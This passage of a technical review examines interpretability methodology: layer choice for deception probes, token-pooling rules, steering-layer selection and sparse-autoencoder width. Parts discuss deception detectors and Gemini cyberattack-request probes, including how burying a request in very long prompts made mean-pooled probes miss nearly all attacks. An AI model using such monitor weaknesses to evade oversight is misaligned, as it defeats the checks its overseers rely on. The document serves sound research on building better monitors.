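The best evidence that layers matter little comes from Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four things:

- the pair of instructions that tells the model to be honest or dishonest
- the set of facts that the model states
- the rule for choosing tokens
- the layer

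They then used an analysis of variance, which divides the spread of the scores among the factors. For the layer, the share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i \left(\bar m_{\text{layer}(i)} - \bar m\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(m_i - \bar m\right)^2}$$

where $m_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar m$ is the average over all the probes, and $\bar m_{\text{layer}(i)}$ is the average over the probes at the same layer as probe $i$. The other factors work the same way.

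| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Another 23.6% of the variance on Gemma remained unexplained. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the wording of the instructions deserved most of the attention, and they fixed layer 20 for the rest of the study. These shares are in squared units, which exaggerates the contrast. The typical difference between instruction pairs is $\sqrt{70.6/2.7} \approx 5$ times the typical difference between layers, rather than 26 times. That is still a big difference, and it is more convincing because it recurs on a much larger model. Most rows of Luikham's table also show little difference between layers. For example, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous responses scores between 0.914 and 0.929 at all five layers.

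But the main sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, which are 48% to 74% of the way through the model. A factor's share depends on the range of options in the sweep, and this one included no early layers. Luikham's probe failed at layers 25% and 31% of the way through its model, earlier than any layer in the sweep.

The share is also an average, so it can hide large effects in single cases. Suppose that one instruction pair gives an AUROC of 0.9 at layer 20 and 0.6 at layer 31, and another pair does the reverse. Both layers average 0.75, so the layer's share is zero, even though the choice of layer changes each pair's AUROC by 0.3. The calculation would count such effects as unexplained variance. Luikham's 25 scores are a real example. The same calculation assigns 82% of their variance to the choice of training and test data and only 5% to the layer, about the same as on Llama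 3.3 70B in the sweep by Natarajan and colleagues. Yet in one of the five rows, the choice of layer determines whether the detector is useful or no better than chance.

Natarajan and colleagues' result is a good reason to improve the instructions before tuning the layer, as long as the layer is somewhere in the middle of the network. It doesn't justify skipping the layer sweep for a particular probe.

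### What does "emerges at layer N" mean?

Researchers are also tempted to infer where in the network a concept forms from curves of probe accuracy by layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives each concept in Gemma-2-2B a "belief point", the layer where its representation consolidates. Truthfulness is strongest in the middle of the network, and toxicity and sentiment consolidate later. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False". Accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When they tested the probes on statements joined by "and" or "or", Llama's peak moved to layer 16.

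When probe accuracy is similar across layers, the reported accuracy depends little on which layer is probed, but claims about where accuracy peaks become unreliable. If accuracy is about 84% at five neighbouring layers, a study can safely report 84% from any of them, but the location of the peak means almost nothing.

Another way to locate a concept is to set an accuracy threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) defines the onset layer as the first one where accuracy reaches 60%. But a weak signal crosses a threshold later than a strong one, even if both start at the same layer. Suppose accuracy for two concepts is 50% up to layer 5, then rises by two points per layer for one and one point per layer for the other. They reach 60% at layers 10 and 15. A paper could report that the second concept emerges five layers later, when it is only harder to read.

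Noise creates a further problem, which Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured. Since a single layer can pass a threshold by luck, an obvious precaution is to require three layers in a row. The precaution fails if neighbouring layers share their luck, as they do in a transformer. To test this, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues made artificial data with 65 stages, in which a weak signal began at stage 20. They gave each stage the noise

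$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\epsilon_{\ell-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_\ell$$

where $\eta_\ell$ is fresh noise and $\rho$ sets how much carries over from the previous stage. With $\rho = 0$, the three-in-a-row rule put the onset at stage 22, two stages late. With $\rho = 0.9$, it put the onset at stage 1. Requiring five in a row gave the right answer, stage 20, although the uncertainty interval still covered stages 0 to 22.

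They then tried the rules on a real network, Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. They shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to find, applying each shuffle to all 48 layers, and set each layer's threshold so that about 5% of shuffled scores would pass. A rule that accepts any single layer reported an onset in about 70% of the shuffled runs. Requiring three layers in a row lowered this to 12% to 17%, and requiring five lowered it to 4% to 7%. If the layers had been independent, three in a row would have passed in only about 0.5% of runs.

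Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had planned to compare onsets across four groups of proteins, but with the real labels, probes could already find binding sites at the first layer in all four, so there were no onsets to compare. They instead used a fallback they had chosen in advance, the layer at which a curve has made 90% of its total gain. With their main set of activations, this was layer 14, 15, 17 and 22 for the four groups. The same group reached 90% last with two other sets of activations, but the order of the other three changed, so they interpreted only the result for the last group.

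### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Long and colleagues suggest that a model told to lie keeps the factual information and swaps the answer in its later layers. They add that their probes can't prove this, so testing it requires an intervention. The most common intervention in recent work on layers is *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the residual stream as the model runs to change its behaviour. Researchers often choose the layer for steering by probe accuracy, assuming that steering works best at the layer where probes are most accurate.

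Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested whether the best layer for probing emotions is also the best for steering them, using three models that handle text, sound and images. The best layers were 27 for probing and 20 for steering in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 25 and 15 in the second model, and 10 and 19 in the third. Adding a "joy" vector at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B raised the measured joy of the output by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector.

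The headline 26-fold gap compares steering at four layers with steering at one. The fairer comparison is between layers 18 and 27 alone, where the effects were 0.15 and 0.02. Wang and colleagues call this a sevenfold gap, but the ratio means little because the smaller effect is indistinguishable from zero. They also conclude that the best steering layer always falls between about 48% and 74% of depth. This rests on only three models, and in the third, steering for joy at four layers had no reliable effect. Probe accuracy was still somewhat informative, since its correlation with steering strength across layers was between 0.36 and 0.55.

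Other studies find that the relationship between probe accuracy and the effect of intervening varies. For speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between probe accuracy and steering benefit in one set-up, where the best layer was 9 for probing and 23 for steering. In another, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers were 13 and 12. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15 of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text. Intervening had the largest effect at layer 5, so the probe narrowed the search to a range of layers but did not identify the best one.

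Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, compared ways of choosing a steering layer without trying the steering first. They steered five models towards six personality traits and measured how likely each model was to give the matching answer. Choosing the layer where the two classes of activation were most separable did worse than choosing at random on three of the five models, but by more than half a point only on Qwen-3B, where it gave 61.1%, against 63.9% for a random layer and 64.3% with no steering. Their own method picks the layer where the differences between paired contrasting activations are most widely scattered. It reached 83.4% on Llama-8B, against 80.0% for a random layer. They count it as beating the strongest earlier method in 10 of 15 comparisons, but that tally uses whichever of two versions of their method did better in each comparison. The choice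 of layer hardly mattered on Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, where all the ways of choosing a single layer came within 0.7 points of each other.

The best steering layer also depends on the behaviour. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model, and the best layers for other behaviours were different. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing every concept at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when another layer would work well. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chooses the layer more directly, by steering in both directions at every layer on validation data and taking the layer with the largest difference. It then searches the nine layers around that one at more strengths.

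Luikham's study suggests that using a probe to choose layers can also rule out layers where steering works. To steer the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Luikham computed difference-of-means directions from the last prompt token of the instructed examples and added them at layers 19 to 32. On the spontaneous scenarios, this raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while random directions left it between 4 and 7. The steered layers included 20 and 25, where a probe trained at the same token on instructed deception had scored 0.500. Because Luikham steered all 14 layers at once, the experiment can't show what layer 20 or 25 would do alone. Still, anyone who had used the probe to decide where to steer would have skipped both.

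## Does it matter which tokens a probe reads?

After choosing a layer, a researcher has one activation for every token but needs a single answer for the whole text. The common ways of getting that answer often perform about equally well on short texts that resemble the training data, but they can perform very differently on long or unfamiliar texts.

### How do the rules work?

Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a linear probe gives token $j$ the score $s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$. Last-token, mean and maximum pooling turn these scores into

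$$s_{\text{last}} = s_n, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_j s_j$$

All-token pooling is a rule for training. Every token becomes a separate example and carries the label of its text. Write $\ell$ for the training loss, $y_i$ for the label of text $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ for its average activation. Training on all tokens and training on averages then minimise different totals:

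$$L_{\text{all}} = \sum_i \sum_j \ell(w \cdot x_{ij} + b,\; y_i), \qquad L_{\text{mean}} = \sum_i \ell(w \cdot \bar{x}_i + b,\; y_i)$$

If a probe's training loss is summed over all tokens, a 400-token text counts forty times as much as a 10-token text, and the probe also learns from words like "the" that may carry no information about the label. If the loss is summed over texts, with one term per text, each text counts once. A probe trained on all tokens still needs a separate rule to combine its token scores at test time.

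Researchers can pool the tokens' activations into one vector before applying a probe, or apply the probe to each token and pool the scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) averages the activations. Bajwa and Poesio average the scores, which lets them draw a heat map of the tokens that raised the result. With a linear probe, averaging gives the same score in either order, but taking the maximum may not.

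If the probe isn't linear, the order can change the average too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that runs each activation through a small neural network and then averages the outputs. Suppose the network only replaces negative numbers with zero, and two tokens have the values 1 and −1. Averaging before the network gives 0, and averaging after it gives 0.5.

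The rule for combining a probe's scores across tokens can also change between training and use, so a paper that names only one rule may have used two. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that check a model's output for harmful content while the model is still writing. In training, the probe's scores are averaged over a sliding window of tokens. In use, they are combined with an exponential moving average because it is more convenient to compute.

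### What kind of claim does each rule suit?

In a made-up deceptive answer of 200 tokens, five tokens score 4, and the other 195 have random scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is $5 \times 4 / 200 = 0.1$, and the maximum is at least 4. In an honest answer of the same length, all 200 scores are random in the same way, so the mean is 0 give or take 0.07. The maximum is about 2.7 on average, and it rises to about 3.4 in an honest answer of 2,000 tokens.

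The table compares the two rules when the same five tokens are part of a longer answer. Each AUROC measures how well the probe separates deceptive answers from honest answers of the same length.

| Length of answer | Mean of deceptive answer | Typical maximum of honest answer | AUROC with mean | AUROC with maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

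The maximum works best at both lengths, but a deployed detector uses one cut-off for all lengths. A cut-off of 3.4 flags about 6.5% of honest 200-token answers and 49% of honest 2,000-token answers. In real text, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the maximum score in honest answers would rise more slowly with length than it does here.

Maximum pooling suits the claim that a text contains something, such as one false sentence in a long report. Mean pooling suits a claim about the text as a whole, such as that it is written in legal language, because one striking phrase shouldn't settle that. Last-token pooling suits a claim about what the model has computed from the whole text, so it makes sense for the Gemma study. "The city of Paris is in France." and its false partner share the first six of their eight tokens, so the activations at those tokens are identical, and averaging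 them in adds only differences between cities.

### What happens when the texts get longer?

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into the length problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes and chose each cut-off on short prompts, then tested on very long ones, made by placing a request before, after or between large amounts of code. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

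One of the rules they tested computes a moving average

$$e_j = \alpha s_j + (1 - \alpha)\, e_{j-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and takes its highest value. Another gives each token a learned weight, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest.

| Probe and rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations |
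|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 70.49% |
| Attention, maximum of rolling means | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |

The first two rows use linear probes trained in the same way and differ only in the rule applied afterwards. On short attacks they are 2.3 points apart, so testing only on short prompts would suggest that the rule hardly matters. On long attacks, mean pooling misses almost everything, while the moving average misses almost nothing. The moving average also raises more false alarms, as we would expect from the worked example.

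Taking the maximum over single tokens, as in the fourth row, misses no long attacks but raises false alarms on 43.97% of ordinary long prompts. With rolling means, false alarms fall to 1.23% and missed attacks rise only to 3.03%, probably because a single stray token can no longer set off the alarm. If the five high-scoring tokens in the worked example are adjacent, a ten-token window containing them averages about 2. In an honest answer of 2,000 tokens, the expected highest window average is at most about 1.1.

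Which rule is best also depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. The Gemini study's overall error score weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The mean scores 6.18%, better than the moving average's 8.63%, even though it misses 99% of long attacks. The rolling means score better than both, at 2.64%. Changing the training data can also fix the problem of missed long attacks. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.34% of them with 1.17% false alarms, but training cost 22 times as much.

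### How much does the rule matter in shorter texts?

The largest comparison, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models. It kept most texts between 300 and 500 tokens long. Hierarchical pooling, a window-based rule, had the highest average AUROC at 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. Reading only the first token gave 0.502, about the same as guessing.

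These averages obscure large differences between concepts. Six concepts were so easy that almost any sensible rule worked. On the concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The five hardest concepts scored around 0.4. Agarwal treats this as close to chance, but a score well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank texts in the wrong order, which a lack of information alone wouldn't cause. The texts for these concepts come in pairs that differ in only a few words. If the two texts in a pair were in different cross-validation folds, the probe may have trained on a near-copy of a test text with the opposite label. Whatever the cause, these five concepts provide little evidence about pooling.

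Agarwal also concludes that the method for computing the concept's direction matters about nine times as much as pooling, but this ratio depends on which options are compared. It divides the gap between the best and worst of four methods (0.147) by the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token (0.016). The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.278, and the gap between the two best methods, difference of means and logistic regression, is only 0.006.

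The best rule varied across smaller studies. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics in text, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) pools a measure of how widely each attention head spreads its attention, instead of activations. The mean was best or tied for best in that study, and the maximum came within about 0.02 AUROC.

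Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that using the probe's score on the last token worked better than using its maximum score across tokens, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models. But they computed the probe's direction from last-token activations and then used it to score every token. They point out that this result shows only that a last-token direction doesn't transfer well to other tokens. A probe trained to score every token might do better with the maximum.

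Token choices that perform alike on data similar to a probe's training data can perform differently on other data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They measured how well the probes' scores picked out unreliable answers, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is chance. On data like the training data, probes that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and probes that read its last token scored 0.57, so a test on that data alone would have made the choice look arbitrary. When the probes were trained on a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09. Probes that read a randomly chosen answer token scored 0.42 on familiar data and 0.20 after training on a different task. The last token's advantage over a random one therefore seems specific to the kind of data the probe was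 trained on.

### Why do deception probes skip the final tokens?

Some pooling rules leave out tokens on purpose. To train a deception probe, Natarajan and colleagues instruct a model to be honest or deceptive, then insert the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. It reads all but the last five tokens of the answer, so for "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." it reads only "The blue whale is the".

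At that point the model could still say "largest" or "smallest", so the activations can reflect an intention to deceive but not yet whether the statement is true. The words are the same in both classes, so a probe couldn't use them to tell the classes apart. But once the statement is complete, the activations may reflect the mismatch between a true sentence and an instruction to lie. A probe that reads the ending could learn to detect that mismatch, which wouldn't help much in catching a model that lies as intended.

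Dropping exactly five tokens is only an approximation, because what remains of a sentence like "Paris is the capital of France, a country in western Europe." still contains the whole fact. The researchers varied the token rule in their main sweep, and it explained only 0.6% of the variance. The options were the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat template's own tokens. None of these kept the whole answer, so the 0.6% figure doesn't show that dropping tokens is unnecessary.

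### Does it matter when the rule is chosen?

Researchers who tune several choices usually do it one at a time, and the order can affect where they end up. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied whether a probe trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, also works on others, such as facts about fictional characters. They tuned their probe on Llama 3.3 70B in three steps:

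1. They fixed logistic regression and average-token training, tested every fifth layer, and kept the best five.
2. At those five layers, they compared three types of probe and three ways of training: on the last token, on the average and on all tokens.
3. They kept logistic regression and the average, and tuned how strongly to penalise large weights.

This led to layer 33. For their other models they kept the same type of probe and token rule and retuned only the layer.

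The first step selects the layers where average-token probes do best, which gives averages an advantage in the second. Suppose average-token probes score 0.95 at layer 33 and 0.85 at layer 58, and last-token probes score 0.93 and 0.97. If layer 58 misses the top five for averages, the search drops it and then picks averages at layer 33, by 0.95 to 0.93. A search that started from the last token would keep layer 58 and choose the last token. Keeping five layers instead of one makes this less likely, and testing every combination of layer and token position would rule it out. Ying and colleagues also always tested on average activations, citing earlier evidence that this works best, so probes trained on single tokens were tested on a different kind of activation from the one they were trained on.

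None of this shows that they chose badly. The risk is greatest for their negative result, that probes trained on other kinds of truth almost entirely fail to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They tuned for transfer among the ordinary kinds of truth, and although they plotted transfer to and from sycophancy at many layers, they didn't retune the token rule. Their probe also differs from the earlier ones they list in both training data and tokens (one earlier probe was trained on all tokens and two on the last), so the differences between the probes can't be attributed to pooling alone.

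Researchers sometimes choose which tokens to read because of the result that choice gives. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, asked whether SAE latents respond to the same meaning in different languages and alphabets. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. For 300 sentences, Karne listed the latents active at the final token and compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, the number of latents two lists share divided by the number in either. Averaged over the layers of Gemma 3 27B, the overlap was 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed, and 0.50 when only the language changed. When all three changed but the meaning stayed the same, it was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

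Karne then repeated the comparison with mean and maximum pooling. Mean pooling kept the same ordering, from alphabet down to meaning, but was "erratic across layers". With maximum pooling, overlap saturated near 1.0, probably because the maximum keeps whatever was strong at any token, including the common words and punctuation that most sentences share. Karne adopted the last token because only that rule cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

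Karne's choice of rule depended on the data, since the separation used to pick it is also the evidence that latents track meaning across languages. Rejecting the maximum is easy to defend, because a measure that is always near 1 can't distinguish anything. Rejecting the mean is more debatable, because its erratic curves may be evidence about how stable the effect is. The ordering is the safer finding because it held under both rules, while the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is specific to last-token pooling. Readers can make this distinction because Karne published the curves for all three rules and explained the choice.

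## Does the size of the dictionary decide which features are found?

Karne's comparison of latents across alphabets depends on which latents the dictionary contains. A researcher can't look up the right width for the dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the width, which the researcher sets, from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. The invented Gemma study uses 64,000 latents, one of the four widths Google offers.

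### What happens to a latent when the dictionary grows?

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. In a small dictionary, one latent was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger one, three latents covered the same text, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary (ASCII) characters. This is *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents in a large dictionary replace a broad latent in a small one.

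Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. Most of its detailed analysis concerned a single run with 4,096 latents, and the feature count follows from the decision to make that dictionary eight times as wide as the layer. The widest run would have given up to 131,072 features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that a large dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent. If larger dictionaries only split latents into more specific ones, researchers can pick whichever size is convenient, but if they also add concepts, a small dictionary will miss some.

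A larger dictionary can also merge concepts that a smaller one keeps apart, which is known as *composition*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), each as its own direction. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

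Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the larger one has half the L0 and therefore a lower training loss. The larger one also has a lower loss under the older penalty on the sum of the latents' values. If all the directions have length 1 and the colour directions are perpendicular to the shape directions, the values for a blue square add up to 2 in the small dictionary and to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ in the large one.

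The larger dictionary is worse for a researcher interested in colour because it has no latent for blue in general. If all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, its latent for blue squares is active on only a third of the blue inputs. She might conclude that the network has no general representation of blue, although both dictionaries were trained on the same network.

### What does a larger dictionary add?

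Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features, none of which can be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304.

To compare two widths, they developed a method called *SAE stitching*. An SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, one per latent, so a researcher can mix latents from two dictionaries:

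$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i + \sum_{j \in T} a'_j\, d'_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller dictionary, $T$ is the set taken from the larger one, and $b$ is a weighted average of the two constant terms, which were almost identical. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the latent in the smaller one whose decoder direction is most similar. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
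2. If the highest similarity is below 0.7, call the latent *novel*. Otherwise, call it a *reconstruction latent*.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that is similar enough, and swap each linked group for its counterparts.

By the end, the smaller dictionary has become the larger one. Leask and colleagues did this in four stages, from 768 latents to 12,288.

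Adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one usually reduced the reconstruction error if its similarity to the nearest latent there was below 0.7, because it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding a latent with a similarity above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then counted the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest, and adding these cut the error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

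Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The gaps also didn't close at any width they tried, and every doubling lowered the error, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

The swaps almost always lowered L0, since the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer active latents. The error fell on average according to the main text, but generally rose according to a caption in the appendix. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced it a lot, but then the typical swap would make the dictionary sparser and less accurate. In some swaps, one latent from the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as the blue-square latent would.

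The 0.7 cut-off is an analytic choice that Leask and colleagues made after exploring the GPT-2 results. When they repeated the experiment on two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, they chose 0.4 in the same way. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 therefore counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so comparing the share of novel latents between the two models would mean little. The conclusion that small dictionaries miss information is safer because it rests on the change in error when a latent is added, and the "make sure" latent falls below both cut-offs.

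### Can a latent be broken down further?

To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on the model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check whether such breakdowns make sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents,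 compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from that dictionary made its reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents from a narrower one.

The breakdown is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is nothing more than its parts. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. The breakdown also depends on the choice of 2,304 meta-latents and an average of four per direction. A wider meta-SAE might have had a meta-latent for Einstein.

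No single width was best in practice. Leask and colleagues used one latent at a time to classify texts in eight datasets, for instance by the sentiment of a product review, and the relationship between width and accuracy varied by dataset. In a test of how well the latents for one concept can be removed without damaging others, wider dictionaries tended to do worse, though not with every increase in width. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths for the task at hand. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

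### What goes wrong in a narrow dictionary?

Choosing a small dictionary to avoid splitting and composition causes another problem, called feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that if two features are correlated and the dictionary has room for only one, the latent for that feature picks up part of the other.

The cause is the squared reconstruction error. Suppose that "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of length 1, that "labrador" occurs only together with "dog", and that the dictionary has a single latent. Say that 30% of activations contain "dog" alone and 10% contain both, which are frequencies that Chanin and colleagues used. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ away from "dog" and towards "labrador", the average error is

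$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A pure "dog" latent, at $\theta = 0$, has an error of 0.1. The minimum error is about 0.07, at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent's direction is 0.96 of "dog" plus 0.29 of "labrador". Tilting the latent slightly toward "labrador" adds very little error on other dogs and removes more error on labradors. Training therefore produces a latent that looks like "dog" but is tilted slightly toward "labrador".

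Chanin and colleagues found that a stronger sparsity penalty can help when the two features are only positively correlated. When one feature makes the other less likely, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty doesn't remove it. When the features were independent, the latent didn't mix them.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained a dictionary, added 64 new latents and continued training. For comparison, they trained a copy on the same text without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging, by containing part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should shift more along the new latents than along random ones. They tried dictionary widths from 128 to 65,536 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but it never reached zero, even at 65,536, about the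 width that the invented study uses. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on cases that have a more specific latent.

### Does the number of features level off?

Measuring a coastline with a shorter ruler gives a longer coastline. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, asked whether counting features with a wider dictionary has the same problem. Their count gives more weight to latents that account for more of the total activation. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of that total, the number of effective features is

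$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one latent has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, which involve deciding whether a short string of bits contains an odd number of ones. These tasks are simple enough that the number of meaningful features has a known limit. They then trained dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents, using sparsity penalties of several strengths. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number was still growing at the largest dictionary size.

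Whether the network appears to have a fixed number of features therefore depends on the sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues interpret the growth at a penalty of 0.01 as feature splitting and the plateau as a property of the network, which is reasonable when the task limits the number of features. Nobody knows that limit for a language model, so a plateau could also mean that the penalty is too strong for more latents to appear.

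They accept that absolute counts vary with the dictionary but argue that comparisons remain valid if every network goes through the same configuration. Their tests support this within limits. They made 100 artificial networks that squeeze 20 features into five neurons to different degrees, and the SAE-based count correlated at 0.94 with a reference value computed directly from the networks' weights. The correlation held across most sparsity penalties and dictionary sizes. It weakened when the penalty was extreme or the dictionary was either too small for the features or large enough to split them. Using the same configuration therefore does not make a comparison valid if that configuration suits one model better than another.

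The number of features found also depends on how they are counted. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but Bereska and colleagues counted 5,600 effective features.

A feature that occupies several dimensions can take up an unpredictable number of latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial activations containing 256 known features. When L0 fell from 64 to 32, the number of latents needed to cover a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed near 8.

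### Can splitting go on forever?

In theory, splitting can continue until every activation has its own latent. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, analyses the loss that penalises the sum of the latents' values. Suppose the dictionary reconstructs an activation from two latents whose directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length 1, so that $\hat{x} = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$. Then

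$$\lVert \hat{x} \rVert \le a_1 + a_2$$

and the two sides are equal only if both directions are the same. A single new latent that points along $\hat{x}$ gives the same reconstruction with a value of $\lVert \hat{x} \rVert$, which means a smaller penalty. If there is no limit on the width, the same replacement works for every activation. One of the best possible dictionaries then has one latent per activation and amounts to a list of the training data.

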